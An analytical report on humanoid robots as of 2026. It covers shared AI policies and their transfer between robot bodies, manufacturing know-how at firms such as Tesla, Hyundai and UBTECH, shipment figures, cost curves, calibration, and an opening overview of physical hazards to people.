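A model can improve without a new machine, but retraining can't add a missing sensor or a stronger motor. Software can also remain in use after a machine is retired. Amazon presented Blue Jay, a system of several robotic arms, in October 2025 and had stopped using it by February 2026. In an update to Greenawalt (2025), *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology*, the company says it will keep using the underlying technology but doesn't specify which parts.

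The argument about cost depends on how many robots share the model. If *F* is the cost of a shared model, *N* the number of robots that use it, *A* the cost of adapting it to one type of body, and *n* the number of robots of that type, then

cost per robot = F/N + A/n

Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and $1 million to adapt to a new robot. A maker with 500 robots that trains its own model pays $200,000 per robot. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites a Counterpoint Research estimate that makers shipped over 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026. If all of those robots shared one model and split its cost equally, the same maker would pay about $4,600 per robot, made up of $2,600 for the model and $2,000 for adaptation. No model runs on nearly that many humanoids, so this example favors sharing. If adaptation cost $90 million, the saving would nearly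 disappear.

Sharing a policy between bodies saves far more on data than on computing. *Any2Any* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) puts the training of NVIDIA's balance controller SONIC at 9,000 processor-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is $18,000, which even a small company could afford. Robbyant, a robotics company owned by China's Ant Group, collected 90,000 hours of recordings from real robots, according to *What if robots could share the same brain?* (Wu, 2026). A hundred robots recording six useful hours a day would need 150 days to produce that much.

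### The interface between policy and body

A team can train a policy away from the robot only if the policy's outputs have a fixed meaning that the robot's software can act on. Three kinds of output are common, and they leave different amounts of work to the lower control layers.

| Policy output | What the robot's own software adds | What limits its use on another body |
|---|---|---|
| Joint targets, such as 29 angles | balance and motor control | limb lengths, and the number and order of joints |
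| Hand positions | the joint angles that put the hands there | reach, and the type of hand |
| Velocity commands, such as "forward at 0.5 m/s" | every step, or the turning of the wheels | stopping distance, and no control of the arms |

Joint targets are the hardest to reuse. Suppose one robot's upper arm and forearm are each 30 cm long, and a larger robot's are each 40 cm. To hold a hand 50 cm from the shoulder, the smaller robot bends its elbow 67 degrees from straight and the larger one 103 degrees. If the larger robot copied the smaller one's elbow angle, its hand would be 17 cm too far from the shoulder. A policy that outputs the hand's position avoids this error because each robot calculates its own elbow angle. However, the smaller robot still couldn't reach a target 70 cm away, because its arm is only 60 cm long.

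The policy's inputs also change with the body. If a new robot's camera points 2 degrees lower than the one that made the recordings, and the software doesn't correct for it, an object 60 cm away appears about 2 cm from its true position. That error is enough to make the robot miss the rim of a bin. When Telexistence, which makes robots for shops, tried NVIDIA's DreamZero, it had to adapt the model to its own robot, cameras and retail tasks. AWS, which supported the trial, called this "uncharted territory".

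Hands differ more between robots than arms do. A simple gripper needs one number for how far it is closed, while the optional hand for Unitree's H2 Plus has 22 movable joints. *CEI* (2026) describes how to convert recordings made with a two-fingered gripper into demonstrations for a many-jointed hand. The method uses manufacturers' files that describe a robot's shape, joints and joint limits. These files don't specify how hard to squeeze, so the converted demonstrations can't either.

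A policy moved to another robot also needs adjusting for that robot's delay. The policy in *Meituan-Robotics-0* sends 30 commands a second, and the software skips at most four out-of-date commands at the start of each new chunk, which covers a delay of about 0.13 seconds. On a robot with a delay of 0.3 seconds, nine commands would be out of date. With the setting unchanged, five of them would remain, and at a hand speed of half a metre per second the commanded position would lag by about 8 cm.

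The fastest layers stay on the robot, as 智东西 notes, even when a supplier trains and simulates the policy in the cloud.

### Training one policy on many bodies

Different robots need different motor commands for the same job, but much else about the job is the same. When lifting a bin, for example, they all see a similar rim and have to reach it with their hands before they lift. *Cross-embodiment training* mixes recordings from several bodies so that the policy learns these common parts once.

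One approach is to convert every recording into the same action format. Meituan did this with 15,060 hours of recordings from 12 types of robot. Its format describes each arm with ten numbers: three for the hand's position relative to the shoulders, six for its orientation and one for the gripper. That makes 20 numbers for two arms. If a robot has only one arm, a mask excludes the unused ten from training, so the policy doesn't learn that the missing arm should stay still. Meituan also removed every recording in which the robot's base moved, so the policy learned nothing about walking.

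Another approach combines a shared core with separate networks for each body. In NVIDIA's GR00T N1, these small networks translate a robot's joint readings into the core's internal numbers and translate the results back into that robot's actions. *HEX* (2026) extends the idea to body parts, which its encoders process separately. Several humanoids can use the same encoders. Other networks, which the software selects as the robot moves, combine the results. A policy moved to a humanoid with familiar arms but unfamiliar legs could then keep more of its training.

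For whole-body controllers, engineers usually retarget human motion to each robot, as described earlier for SONIC. *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) goes further, with a single walking policy trained on many generated humanoid bodies. According to the paper, earlier methods assumed that robots had matching inputs and outputs and moved in similar ways, which is untrue of humanoids.

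Developers can also start with data collected without a robot. Xiaomi (2026) first trained its model on 100,000 hours from hand-held recorders, then added robot data, including over 7,200 hours it had recorded in real homes. The home data was small next to the hand-held data, but it was still more than four times what the Toyota group used in total.

### How much carries over

Researchers ran the first large tests of transfer between robot bodies in 2023, using the shared Open X-Embodiment recordings. On robots with little data of their own, a policy trained on the pooled recordings succeeded about 50% more often on average than the methods the robots' own laboratories had developed. In a second test, Google DeepMind tested one of its robots on skills that appeared only in recordings from a different arm. A large model trained with that arm's recordings succeeded in 75.8% of attempts, compared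 with 42.8% when trained without them.

Two years later, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini Robotics 1.5 could perform tasks on Apollo, a humanoid made by Apptronik, that its training data showed only on a pair of table-mounted arms. The company credits a training method called *motion transfer*, which aligns movements across its robots. The model had already trained on Apollo doing other tasks, so these were new tasks on a familiar body. MoveTheNeedle.news describes a similar result for π0.7, which folded clothes on two UR5e industrial arms after learning to fold only on much smaller ones. That model also had recordings of the UR5e arms doing other jobs.

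A body that the model has never controlled is a harder test. The developers of DreamZero adapted it to a new two-armed robot with 30 minutes of recordings. In October 2026 some of them, now at the company Dream Labs, released a successor, Dream-1, that they say needs no recordings from a new robot. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) shows Dream-1 working on robots from many makers, including one first released 18 years ago. The company calls these "early signs" of the ability. It selected the simulated runs that it shows, so they don't indicate how often Dream-1 fails. All the robots it names as suitable have two arms with simple grippers.

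Data requirements look different when developers report success rates for real work. Meituan tested its policy on a pair of AgileX arms, using 650 to 800 recordings for each of three tasks, or very roughly 3 to 10 hours of movement per task. Neither Meituan's policy nor Physical Intelligence's π0.5 could fold a garment within the two-minute limit after training on 400 demonstrations. Both improved once people had recorded corrections. The best version plugged in an Ethernet cable in 70% of 30 trials (95% interval about 54% to 86%). Meituan compared its policy with rival models but not with a version trained on only one type of robot, so these results can't show how much the other 11 types helped.

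Robbyant's first model needed fewer recordings per task. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports that the model beat its competitors on four types of two-armed robot with 130 recordings for each of 100 tasks, which is still 13,000 per type of robot.

### Moving a balance controller to another humanoid

The best-measured humanoid result of 2026 surprisingly concerns the whole-body controller, the layer that depends most on the body. Yang and colleagues at LimX Dynamics, a Chinese robot maker, moved SONIC from Unitree's G1 to LimX's own Oli. The G1 is 1.32 m tall and weighs 35 kg, while Oli is 1.65 m and 55 kg.

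They began with a table that matches each joint on the new robot to one on the old, fills gaps with zeros and leaves out extra joints, such as the two in Oli's neck. This isn't enough for Oli's hips, because the joint that swings each leg forward has an axis tilted by 25 degrees. Turning that joint 30 degrees moves the leg about 27 degrees around a level axis and 13 degrees around a second one, so the software has to convert between the two arrangements. On some robots, two motors move each ankle together through rods, which requires another conversion.

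The remaining difference is physical, since a heavier leg needs more torque for the same movement. Yang and colleagues kept SONIC's trained weights fixed and learned a small correction to them. For a layer whose weights form a table *W*, the corrected layer is

W′ = W + BA

where *B* is a tall, narrow table and *A* a short, wide one. If *W* has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and *B* has 16 columns, the correction has 32,000 numbers instead of a million. In another of their transfers, from Oli to LimX's Luna, the correction amounted to 5.26% of the network. It scored higher there than retraining all the weights.

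On fast movements in simulation, the adapted controller completed 90.6% of test motions on Oli, compared with 83.1% for a controller trained from scratch. The average joint position error fell from 70 mm to 47 mm. Adaptation took 90 processor-hours on average, 1% of what SONIC's original training took. Yang and colleagues also report using 1% as much data, but the motion collection they used, AMASS, holds over 40 hours. That is closer to 6% of SONIC's 611 hours, unless they filtered most of it out.

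The controller trained from scratch had the same small computing budget, so the comparison shows that transfer is faster. It is not known whether the adapted controller matches one fully trained on Oli. The real Oli walked, ran and danced, but no success rate has been published. *GigaBrain-WBC-0.5* (2026) describes a similar transfer from the G1 to another humanoid, the Maker L01, again as a demonstration.

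| What the developers moved | Test robot | Data from that robot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks learned on table-mounted arms (Gemini Robotics 1.5) | Apollo humanoid | other tasks only |
| Folding clothes (π0.7) | two UR5e arms | other tasks only |
| General handling skills (DreamZero) | a two-armed robot | 30 minutes |
| General handling skills (Dream-1) | various two-armed robots with grippers | none |
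| Tabletop skills (Meituan) | two AgileX arms | 650–800 recordings per task |
| Balance and whole-body motion (SONIC) | LimX Oli humanoid | none from the real robot; human motion retargeted to it in simulation |

The transfers with the least data come as demonstrations, and dependable work still takes hours of recordings on the robot that will do it. People who sell robots don't claim otherwise. Yao Maoqing, a senior executive at the humanoid maker AgiBot, said in July 2026 that the industry still had no common representation that works across tasks, places and robots, as 董 reports in *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年！*

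### One firm or several

Figure and Tesla build both the robot and its policy. Figure ended a partnership with OpenAI in February 2025, and its CEO, Brett Adcock, argued that a robot company can't outsource its AI any more than it can outsource its hardware. A company that builds both can add a palm camera because the policy needs one, and train the policy with the exact delays of its own computers. If a robot drops a bin, the same company employs the engineers who can check the wrist motor and those who can check the training data. The drawbacks are that the company has to succeed at both and gets its robot data mainly from its own fleet.

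Model suppliers can draw on data from many fleets. Robbyant's data covers 20 robot configurations from 17 brands. Leju, a Chinese humanoid maker, retrained one of Robbyant's models on recordings from its own KUAVO robots and released the result in August 2026, according to Wu. Google DeepMind works with Apptronik and Boston Dynamics, and NVIDIA publishes its GR00T models for others to adapt. The American company Skild is developing one model for many kinds of robot. Physical Intelligence says in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) that customers of its hosted service can also upload recordings and adapt a model to their own robots.

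A small maker gets a far better policy this way than it could afford to train. It also comes to depend on the supplier's prices and plans, and its recordings may improve a model that its competitors use. More suppliers are appearing, which should weaken that dependence. Black Forest Labs and Runway, both known for image and video generation, now offer robot models that anyone can download, *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) and *Praxis-1*.

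Amazon fits both descriptions. HumanoidMegaHub reported on 5 December 2026 that the company had built a robot model with 62 billion parameters, about 13 times the size of π0.7, and was running it on 500 robots. Amazon develops robots, employs the people who work beside them and trains models. Through AWS, it also sells tools based on that experience to other robot companies.

General-purpose language models may become another option. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. The result was good after five attempts. Painting allows long pauses between movements. The lower control layers of a walking robot can't wait that long, but a model like this could plan the steps for a faster policy to carry out.

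For now, the evidence favours buying the policy from a supplier if a maker has few robots and uses common grippers. The case for developing the policy and body in one firm is stronger when the hardware is unusual or the work needs tight timing. No published test has compared the two arrangements on the same job.

### Should the body and the policy be designed together?

Part of what looks like control happens in the body. In 1990 the engineer Tad McGeer described legs that walked down a gentle slope without motors or a computer, because their proportions made each swing lead into the next. AthenaZero's cable-driven fingers are similar, and soft fingertips make up for small errors in position. Critics of developing the policy separately from the body conclude that a team designing a policy for all bodies will neglect what a particular body does well.

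Supporters can reply that a policy doesn't need a description of such effects to use them. If operators record data with the soft hand, the recordings include how the hand gives, and the policy learns movements that rely on it. Engineers can also test one fixed policy on several simulated bodies to find out which makes the task easiest. The teams developing the body and the policy can still learn from each other while working separately.

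This reply works as long as the interface can carry the relevant information. Meituan's format has one number for each gripper and no place for finger joints, stiffness or touch. A maker that attaches a 22-joint hand has to reduce it to open and closed, or add new outputs and train them on its own recordings, with little help from other robots' data. This fits the results above, where Dream-1 works without new data only on simple grippers. Developing the policy separately probably does very little harm to performance when the task is lifting bins, but the critics have the better argument about threading a cable by feel, at least until many robots share similar hands and touch sensors.

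### Who is responsible when the parts come from different companies

R-noid is a wheeled humanoid from the American company Robot.com. 智东西 reported in June 2026 that about a dozen customers were using nearly 40 R-noids, and that Robot.com and Physical Intelligence were developing a custom model for the robot. One R-noid packs orders at a golf course in New York and loads food into delivery robots. Suppose this R-noid is running the custom model when its arm reaches too far and hits a worker's hand. The table shows how each company could have caused this.

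| Party | What it controls | A possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Robot.com, the maker | joints, cameras, firmware, speed limits | the robot's description file contains a wrong arm length |
| Physical Intelligence, the model supplier | training data, trained weights, updates | the model misjudges the distance to a new kind of packaging |
| The golf course, the employer | layout, lighting, tasks, staff training | someone knocks the camera while cleaning |

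Every party may have tested its own part correctly. If the camera is knocked 2 degrees out of line, the model responds to the image as it did in the supplier's tests and the arm goes exactly where the model directs it, but the hand ends up 2 cm from where it should be. Only a test of the complete robot at the golf course could find this fault, so somebody has to agree to do that test and repeat it after changes.

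The division is less clear when customers adapt the model. A maker that uploads poor demonstrations to Physical Intelligence's service has helped train the policy that later fails. Physical Intelligence says it can rapidly update the models underneath the service. That brings improvements to every customer, but an employer who approved a robot with one version has no test results for the next. The parties would need to agree on who can install an update and which tests must come first. With a downloaded model, the maker decides when to change versions, but the model's developer may not know that the robot exists.

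Contracts can settle who pays for an injury, within the limits of each party's legal duties, but to find the cause an investigator needs the camera images, the model's version, its outputs and the measured joint angles, all with matching timestamps. When the model runs in a supplier's data centre, the robot's own log may contain only the commands it received. The employer then has to ask the supplier for the rest, and the supplier may itself be at fault.

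## How manufacturing know-how passes between robot programmes

A small robot maker can buy or download a policy, but it still has to build thousands of bodies that respond to that policy in nearly the same way. Learning to wind motors, grind screws and catch faults before a robot leaves the factory can take years. Companies try to shorten that time by using knowledge from sources such as car plants, parts suppliers and their own earlier robots.

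### What a company can bring in

Component designs are the easiest know-how to transfer because they exist as drawings and files. Unitree built four-legged robots before humanoids and makes its own motors, reducers (gearboxes) and sensors, according to Robotics & Automation News (2026). Its engineers presumably started their first humanoid with joints they already understood. But a drawing of a finished part leaves out most of what the factory does to make it.

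Production processes are harder to move. In motor winding, a machine lays copper wire into slots around the motor, and more copper in the same slot lowers electrical resistance. If one factory fills 45% of each slot and another fills 55%, the second factory's motors give off about 18% less heat at the same current. Both could be working from the same drawing, because the difference comes from the wire tension, the order of the turns and the machine's settings, which operators find partly by trial and error. A newcomer can buy the same machine but has to repeat some of the trials.

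Buying from an established supplier avoids many of those trials, but the buyer then depends on the supplier's capacity and prices, and the supplier can sell the same gearbox to a competitor. The supplier also has little reason to change its process for an order of 500.

Some know-how is never written down, so a company can lose it when the people who have it leave. Their experience is most useful when the new problem resembles the old one. Tesla has its self-driving software team working on its humanoid, Optimus, because both products turn camera images into control commands, but working on cars did not teach that team how to make a durable finger.

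Quality systems are the routines for inspecting parts, recording how each robot was assembled and tracing faults. They transfer well between products, since a station that records how tightly it turned each screw works the same way for a car door and a robot's knee. But engineers have to learn again which measurements are acceptable for each new product. If a new wrist vibrates slightly, they can't tell whether the wrist will last 50 hours or 5,000 until many like it have run that long.

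### Tesla's car factory

Tesla is making the largest attempt so far to apply a carmaker's knowledge to building robots. Construction for Optimus in Fremont, California, began after the company removed its Model S and Model X lines, according to Tesla's update for the second quarter of 2026. By October the new line had started early production. Elon Musk, the chief executive, said that most of the line was in place and that it could eventually build a million robots a year. Reaching that rate, about one robot every 30 seconds around the clock, would take "a year, maybe longer", he said (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*).

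Tesla's car business provided the building, money and software team for Optimus, but few of the suppliers. On Tesla's second-quarter earnings call (2026), Musk said that a carmaker can buy wheels, mirrors and windscreens from existing suppliers, but for Optimus "there is no supply chain". Tesla has had to create one or make the parts itself. Musk expects a long, slow start because nearly every part is new.

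Optimus has about 10,000 parts, according to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026), and the scarcest one limits output. If each part had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being late or faulty, independently of the others, 63% of the robots would be held up by at least one part.

Tesla's advantage in data didn't carry over to robots either. Customers' cars supply it with driving data, but it has no comparable fleet of robots. It plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 of them to practise tasks in what it calls the Optimus Academy (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). That is about a quarter to a half of all the humanoids that Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, counted worldwide in the first nine months of 2026.

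Tesla's schedule has also slipped. In late 2025 Musk postponed the start of the production line to late 2026, according to Longport, and Tesla met that later date. The number of robots the line has built is unknown, since Tesla left the space for Optimus capacity blank in its third-quarter report.

In October 2026 Musk said that deliveries to other companies would begin around the end of 2027. In early December he gave the fourth quarter of 2027 as the date for large-scale production, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla's Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026). Hale (2026) notes in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* that Musk did not give a number of robots for that date.

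Hyundai, which has controlled Boston Dynamics since 2021, announced in January 2026 that its parts company, Hyundai Mobis, would supply the actuators for Atlas. It also announced plans for a factory able to build 30,000 robots a year by 2028. Mobis makes electric power steering, which combines a motor, a gear, a sensor and a control board, much as a robot joint does. A steering unit doesn't have to support a leg, but it is closer to a robot joint than anything on Tesla's list of windscreens and mirrors. Lambert thinks Boston Dynamics and the Chinese carmaker XPeng are at least as far along as Tesla.

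### Suppliers and contract manufacturers

Schaeffler, a German maker of bearings and car parts, connects several robot programmes. In 2023 it bought Ewellix, a manufacturer of precision screws and linear actuators. In 2024 it invested in Agility and agreed to buy Digit robots for its own plants. HumanoidMegaHub reported in November 2026 that Schaeffler was betting €400 million on humanoids while cutting 3,460 jobs.

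A supplier in this position can learn how its customers' joints fail and how a humanoid performs in the supplier's own factories. If it improves the heat treatment of a bearing after one customer's complaint, the next customer gets the better bearing without knowing why it is better. This helps small makers most. A maker whose joints are its main advantage may therefore prefer to build them itself, as Unitree does.

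Contract manufacturers assemble products that other companies design. In February 2025 Apptronik agreed with Jabil, an American contract manufacturer, that Jabil would build Apptronik's Apollo humanoid and also try out Apollos in its own factories. Jabil already had purchasing staff, assembly staff and inspection routines, which Apptronik would otherwise have needed years to build up. The drawback is that the contractor's staff, rather than the designers, find out that a cable is hard to route or that a connector often comes loose. Unless they report such problems, the designers repeat them in the next model.

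Knowledge about deploying robots can spread faster than knowledge about making them. In June 2026 eight robots from AgiBot, the Shanghai company that ships the most humanoids, loaded and unloaded parts on a tablet line at Longcheer, a Chinese contract manufacturer. *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (于, 2026) reports that the first workstation took about four months to set up and later copies took one to two weeks. The copies used the same robot for the same job, so the figures don't show how long a different job would take.

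### Lessons from the previous robot

Agility's robots have worked more than 65,000 hours and operate at nine customer sites, according to Claims Journal. Agility learned from that work what to change in Digit 5, which has new legs for repeated lifting and can carry 23 kg, up from 16 kg. It also learned that its customers couldn't fit many robots behind barriers. Daniel Diez, its chief business officer, gives the example of 150 robots, each needing a 10-by-20-foot plexiglass enclosure. Together, those enclosures would cover about 2,800 square metres.

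Agility therefore carried over mostly a better list of requirements from the old Digit to the new one. What it learned about how parts wear applies only to the parts it kept. The new legs have hardly any working hours, and Agility can't tell from the 65,000 hours how long they will last.

Figure learned a more specific lesson from its robots at BMW's plant. It reported in November 2025 that the forearm was the part that failed most often, because it packs three joints, their electronics and moving cables into a small space. The weakness emerged over months of repeating one movement on a production line, though bench testing might have revealed it eventually. For Figure 03, the company removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist and connected each motor controller directly to the main computer.

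Figure also changed how it makes the parts. It cut many pieces of Figure 02 from solid metal, which suits small numbers, but moved to casting, moulding and stamping for Figure 03, so it had to learn new processes for a robot that looks much like the old one. Suppose a bracket costs $200 to cut, or $5 to mould after the company has paid $50,000 for the mould. Moulding is cheaper overall from the 257th bracket. Each design change that needs a new mould costs another $50,000, so a maker wants its design settled before it switches.

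### Hands, screws and hard landings

易 reports that most of Optimus's mechanical and electrical design has settled, except for the hand. Musk told analysts that the fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects but still survive constant wear, and that a robot's skin can't heal. A Tesla engineer added that some of the custom gears might not be reliable enough yet. Cars have no part like a hand, so neither Tesla's factories nor its suppliers had an existing process for making one.

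Precision screws are a more familiar product, but few factories can make them in the quantities that humanoids would need. The planetary roller screw, the type best suited to heavily loaded legs, has threaded rollers between the rod and the nut that spread the load over dozens of contact points. The load spreads evenly only if the threads match to within a few thousandths of a millimetre. A thread that stands slightly too high carries more load than the others and wears out first. Manufacturers have to grind these threads into hardened steel, which is slow and needs specialised machines.

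Walking adds a load that most factory robots never experience. When a foot lands, the floor suddenly turns the leg's joints, and the gears have to speed up the motors' rotors. For the motor in the first section's table of gear ratios, if a landing changes a joint's speed by 5 radians per second within a hundredth of a second, speeding up the rotor takes 29 N·m at a gear ratio of 22:1 and 380 N·m at 80:1. The gear teeth carry this load on top of the robot's weight.

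Musk says Optimus must not wear out after a month of use. A robot that lands on each foot once per second for 16 hours a day makes 1.7 million landings per leg in a month. Carmakers know a great deal about repeated impacts, but they handle them by putting tyres and springs between the road and the motor. Soft legs would also absorb shocks, but would slow balance corrections.

### How many robots, and who buys them

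Counterpoint Research counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). The five largest makers, all Chinese, shipped 85% of them.

Other counts differ considerably. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares three counts for the first half of the year, from Counterpoint, the research firm Smart Analytics Global and a Chinese industry alliance. TechNode (2026) reports that the research firm Omdia expected about 13,000 shipments for 2025, while Robotics & Automation News reports about 16,000 installations for that year.

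| Period | Who counted | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Omdia | about 13,000 |
| First half of 2026 | Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 |
| First half of 2026 | Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 |
| First half of 2026 | Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | over 30,000, from Chinese makers alone |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Counterpoint Research | over 16,000 |

Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026) warns that many of these estimates rest on the companies' own figures. Makers' forecasts deserve even more caution. In July, AgiBot expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026. By Counterpoint's figures, it shipped 9,700 in the first half and 28.8% of the third-quarter total, or about 4,600. It would have to ship over 25,000 more in the last three months to reach even the lower end of its forecast.

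Few of these robots do factory work. In the first half of 2026, more than 60% of shipments were for entertainment, research or recording training data, according to Counterpoint Research (2026). *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (杨, 2026) reports that another 19% were for guiding visitors or serving customers in shops. Manufacturing received 13% and warehousing 5%, about 4,000 robots in total. Parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

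TechNode (2026) gives a very different breakdown for the 19,100 count, with industrial and commercial uses making up over 70%. Both breakdowns could be right if "commercial" includes dance performances at shopping centres. A weak gearbox may go unnoticed for years in a robot that performs for an hour a day, so high shipments are only modest evidence that makers know how to build a robot for factory shifts.

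Industrial buyers are moving carefully. GXO and Apptronik plan to start trials of Apollo in 2027 and, if they succeed, roll out up to 1,000 robots over four years, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Agility has about $300 million in multi-year orders but took in only $1.8 million in 2025.

UBTECH, the third-largest maker in the latest quarter, is building for industrial demand. On 12 September it opened a plant in Liuzhou, in southern China, that can build more than 10,000 legged and wheeled robots a year, according to Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026). UBTECH aims to finish a robot there every ten minutes. At that pace, 10,000 robots would take about 1,670 hours, or some 210 eight-hour shifts, which is less than one shift per working day over a year.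 UBTECH has so far confirmed the pace only in simulation and in the plant's first runs.

Much of the plant's routine resembles a car factory's. Automatic stations fit more than 2,000 screws per robot and record the torque and angle of each one. Every robot then spends over four hours exercising its joints, walking and carrying loads. A new robot arrives every ten minutes, so at least 24 must be on test at any time. Demand is less certain than capacity. UBTECH delivered about 1,000 humanoids in the first half of the year and has raised its 2026 target for its main factory model, the Walker S, to 5,000.

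### What experience does to cost

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by a steady percentage every time total production doubled. *Wright's law* gives the cost of the *n*th unit as

C(n) = C(1) · n^(log₂ b)

where *b* is the share of the cost that remains after each doubling. If the cost falls 15% per doubling, b is 0.85 and the exponent is about −0.234. Going from 1,000 robots to 38,000 multiplies the total by 38, or 5.25 doublings, and the cost per robot falls to

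38^(−0.234) ≈ 0.43

or 43% of what it was. The result depends heavily on *b*. At 0.9 the cost falls only to 58%, and at 0.8 it falls to 31%.

The law can also be used to estimate how much companies save when knowledge passes between them. Suppose five makers have each built 7,600 robots, 38,000 in all. If none of them learns from the others, each has the costs of a company that has made 7,600. If they share everything through common suppliers and staff who change jobs, each has costs 31% lower at b = 0.85, as if it had made all 38,000 itself. Real companies fall somewhere between these two cases.

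New designs weaken the effect. If hands make up 30% of a robot's cost and the maker keeps redesigning them, they may never get cheaper. In that case, even if the rest of the robot falls to 43% of its original cost, the whole robot falls only to 60%.

Makers rarely publish their actual costs, but AgiBot's revenue allows a rough check. The company took in 1.05 billion yuan in 2025 and close to 2 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Dividing these figures by 5,168 and 9,700 robots respectively gives a little over 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) per robot in both periods. Meanwhile, AgiBot's total production roughly tripled, which at b = 0.85 should have reduced costs by about 23%.

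The figures don't support assuming a 15% fall, though they are still consistent with Wright's law. AgiBot may have kept the savings as profit, sold more of its expensive models or earned more from software and services.

A drop in list prices can overstate improvements in manufacturing. Unitree offered its H1 humanoid for about $90,000 in 2023 and its G1 from $16,000 in 2024. The G1 is a much smaller robot, so most of that drop must come from building a different product.

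### Magnets and Chinese parts

The motors described in the first section need strong permanent magnets, usually made of neodymium, iron and boron. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) cites a McKinsey estimate that China has 90% of the world's capacity to produce permanent magnets for motors. Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, cited the figure when she asked the US government to help reduce dependence on China. Agility would benefit from such help, but the risk is real. In April 2025 China began to require export licences for several rare-earth metals and magnets containing them, and Musk said that month that the rule had affected Optimus.

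Replacing the magnets with common ferrite ones, which contain no rare earths, would make the motors hotter or heavier. Ferrite magnets have roughly a third of the field strength, so a motor of the same size would need about three times the current for the same torque and would produce about nine times the heat. A larger motor avoids the extra heat but adds weight to the limb. A wheeled warehouse robot might tolerate that weight in its base, but a humanoid has to swing much of it around with its arms and legs.

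Gears, screws and complete joints raise the same problem to a lesser degree. Companies outside China can make them, as Schaeffler does, but China's robot makers have given Chinese suppliers far more orders to learn from. *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that even Tesla, which makes many parts itself, has been considering Chinese suppliers for Optimus. Buying from them would let Tesla benefit from what they learned on competitors' robots, but it would also leave Tesla more exposed to future export rules.

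### Robots of the same model differ

Two robots from the same production line are never identical. One may have a motor that gives slightly less torque for the same current, a stiffer gearbox, or a head camera that points half a degree lower. A shared policy sends both robots the same commands, so these differences make them move differently.

Suppose a joint with the stiffness given in the section on balance is holding a 10 kg bin half a metre away. If its motor produces 5% less torque than the software assumes, the joint sags further and the bin ends up about 6 mm lower. Errors in the joints' zero positions add to this. An error of 0.01 radians at both the shoulder and the elbow can put a hand 60 cm from the shoulder and 30 cm from the elbow up to 9 mm out of position.

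Such errors stay with a particular robot. Suppose the sideways error of the hand varies across a fleet with a standard deviation of 7 mm, and the task tolerates 10 mm. About 15% of the robots fall outside the limit and miss on nearly every attempt, while the others almost always succeed. The fleet's average success rate of 85% would look like the result of a policy that fails occasionally, and engineers might spend weeks retraining it when the fault lies in a few dozen arms. A policy that uses a wrist camera to track the hand can correct part of the error, but a fault in the camera's mounting introduces another error.

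These differences also affect the training data. If one robot's elbow sensor reads a degree high and another's a degree low, their recordings pair the same scene with different joint angles. The data doesn't indicate which reading is right, so the network learns something in between, or learns to rely less on joint readings.

The calibration mentioned in the first section corrects for these differences. For the joints and cameras, the robot can hold a printed pattern in front of its head camera in many poses. Software then looks for the corrections δ that minimise

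Σ ‖zᵢ − f(qᵢ + δ)‖²

Here *zᵢ* is where the pattern appears in image *i*, *qᵢ* is the set of joint readings for that pose, and *f* calculates where the pattern should appear. The unknowns can include the camera's position and direction. For the motors, the robot can hold a known weight while the software records the current.

Gearboxes change as they wear in, as the one at KAIST did, so a maker should calibrate the robot after that. A long test like the one at Liuzhou is a good way to wear them in first. Calibration also has to continue after delivery, because a technician who replaces a forearm at a warehouse changes the robot's measurements.

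The factory and the model's developers need to agree on how large a robot's zero-position errors can be. SONIC's training covered errors only up to 0.01 radians, so an error of 0.02 radians in a finished robot is outside the range the controller was trained on. The factory can tighten its tolerance, which makes each robot more expensive, or the developers can train for larger errors, which may make every robot move less precisely.

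A change of supplier can break such an agreement without anyone noticing. If a new gearbox has 20% more friction but still meets the purchasing department's specification, every robot built after the change will move a little differently. The model's developers can find the cause quickly only if the factory's records show which gearbox went into which robot.

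## How a humanoid can injure people, and why cutting the power can make it worse

A humanoid robot can injure people by hitting them, trapping part of their body, falling on them, dropping what it carries, or catching fire. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies, most of which dealt with physical safety. Injury records are much scarcer than studies, because few humanoids have worked close to people for long.

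### Five hazards, ranked by evidence

| Hazard | Best evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Striking a person | deaths and injuries from fixed robot arms; humanoids that hit children at shows | injuries per working hour |
| Trapping or crushing | deaths from fixed industrial robots | documented cases with humanoids |
| Falling on a person | frequent falls in tests, and simple physics | documented injuries to bystanders |
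| Dropping a load | drops in robot trials, and simple physics | documented injuries |
| Battery or electrical fire | a robot that threw sparks after a fall | the cause, and how often it happens |

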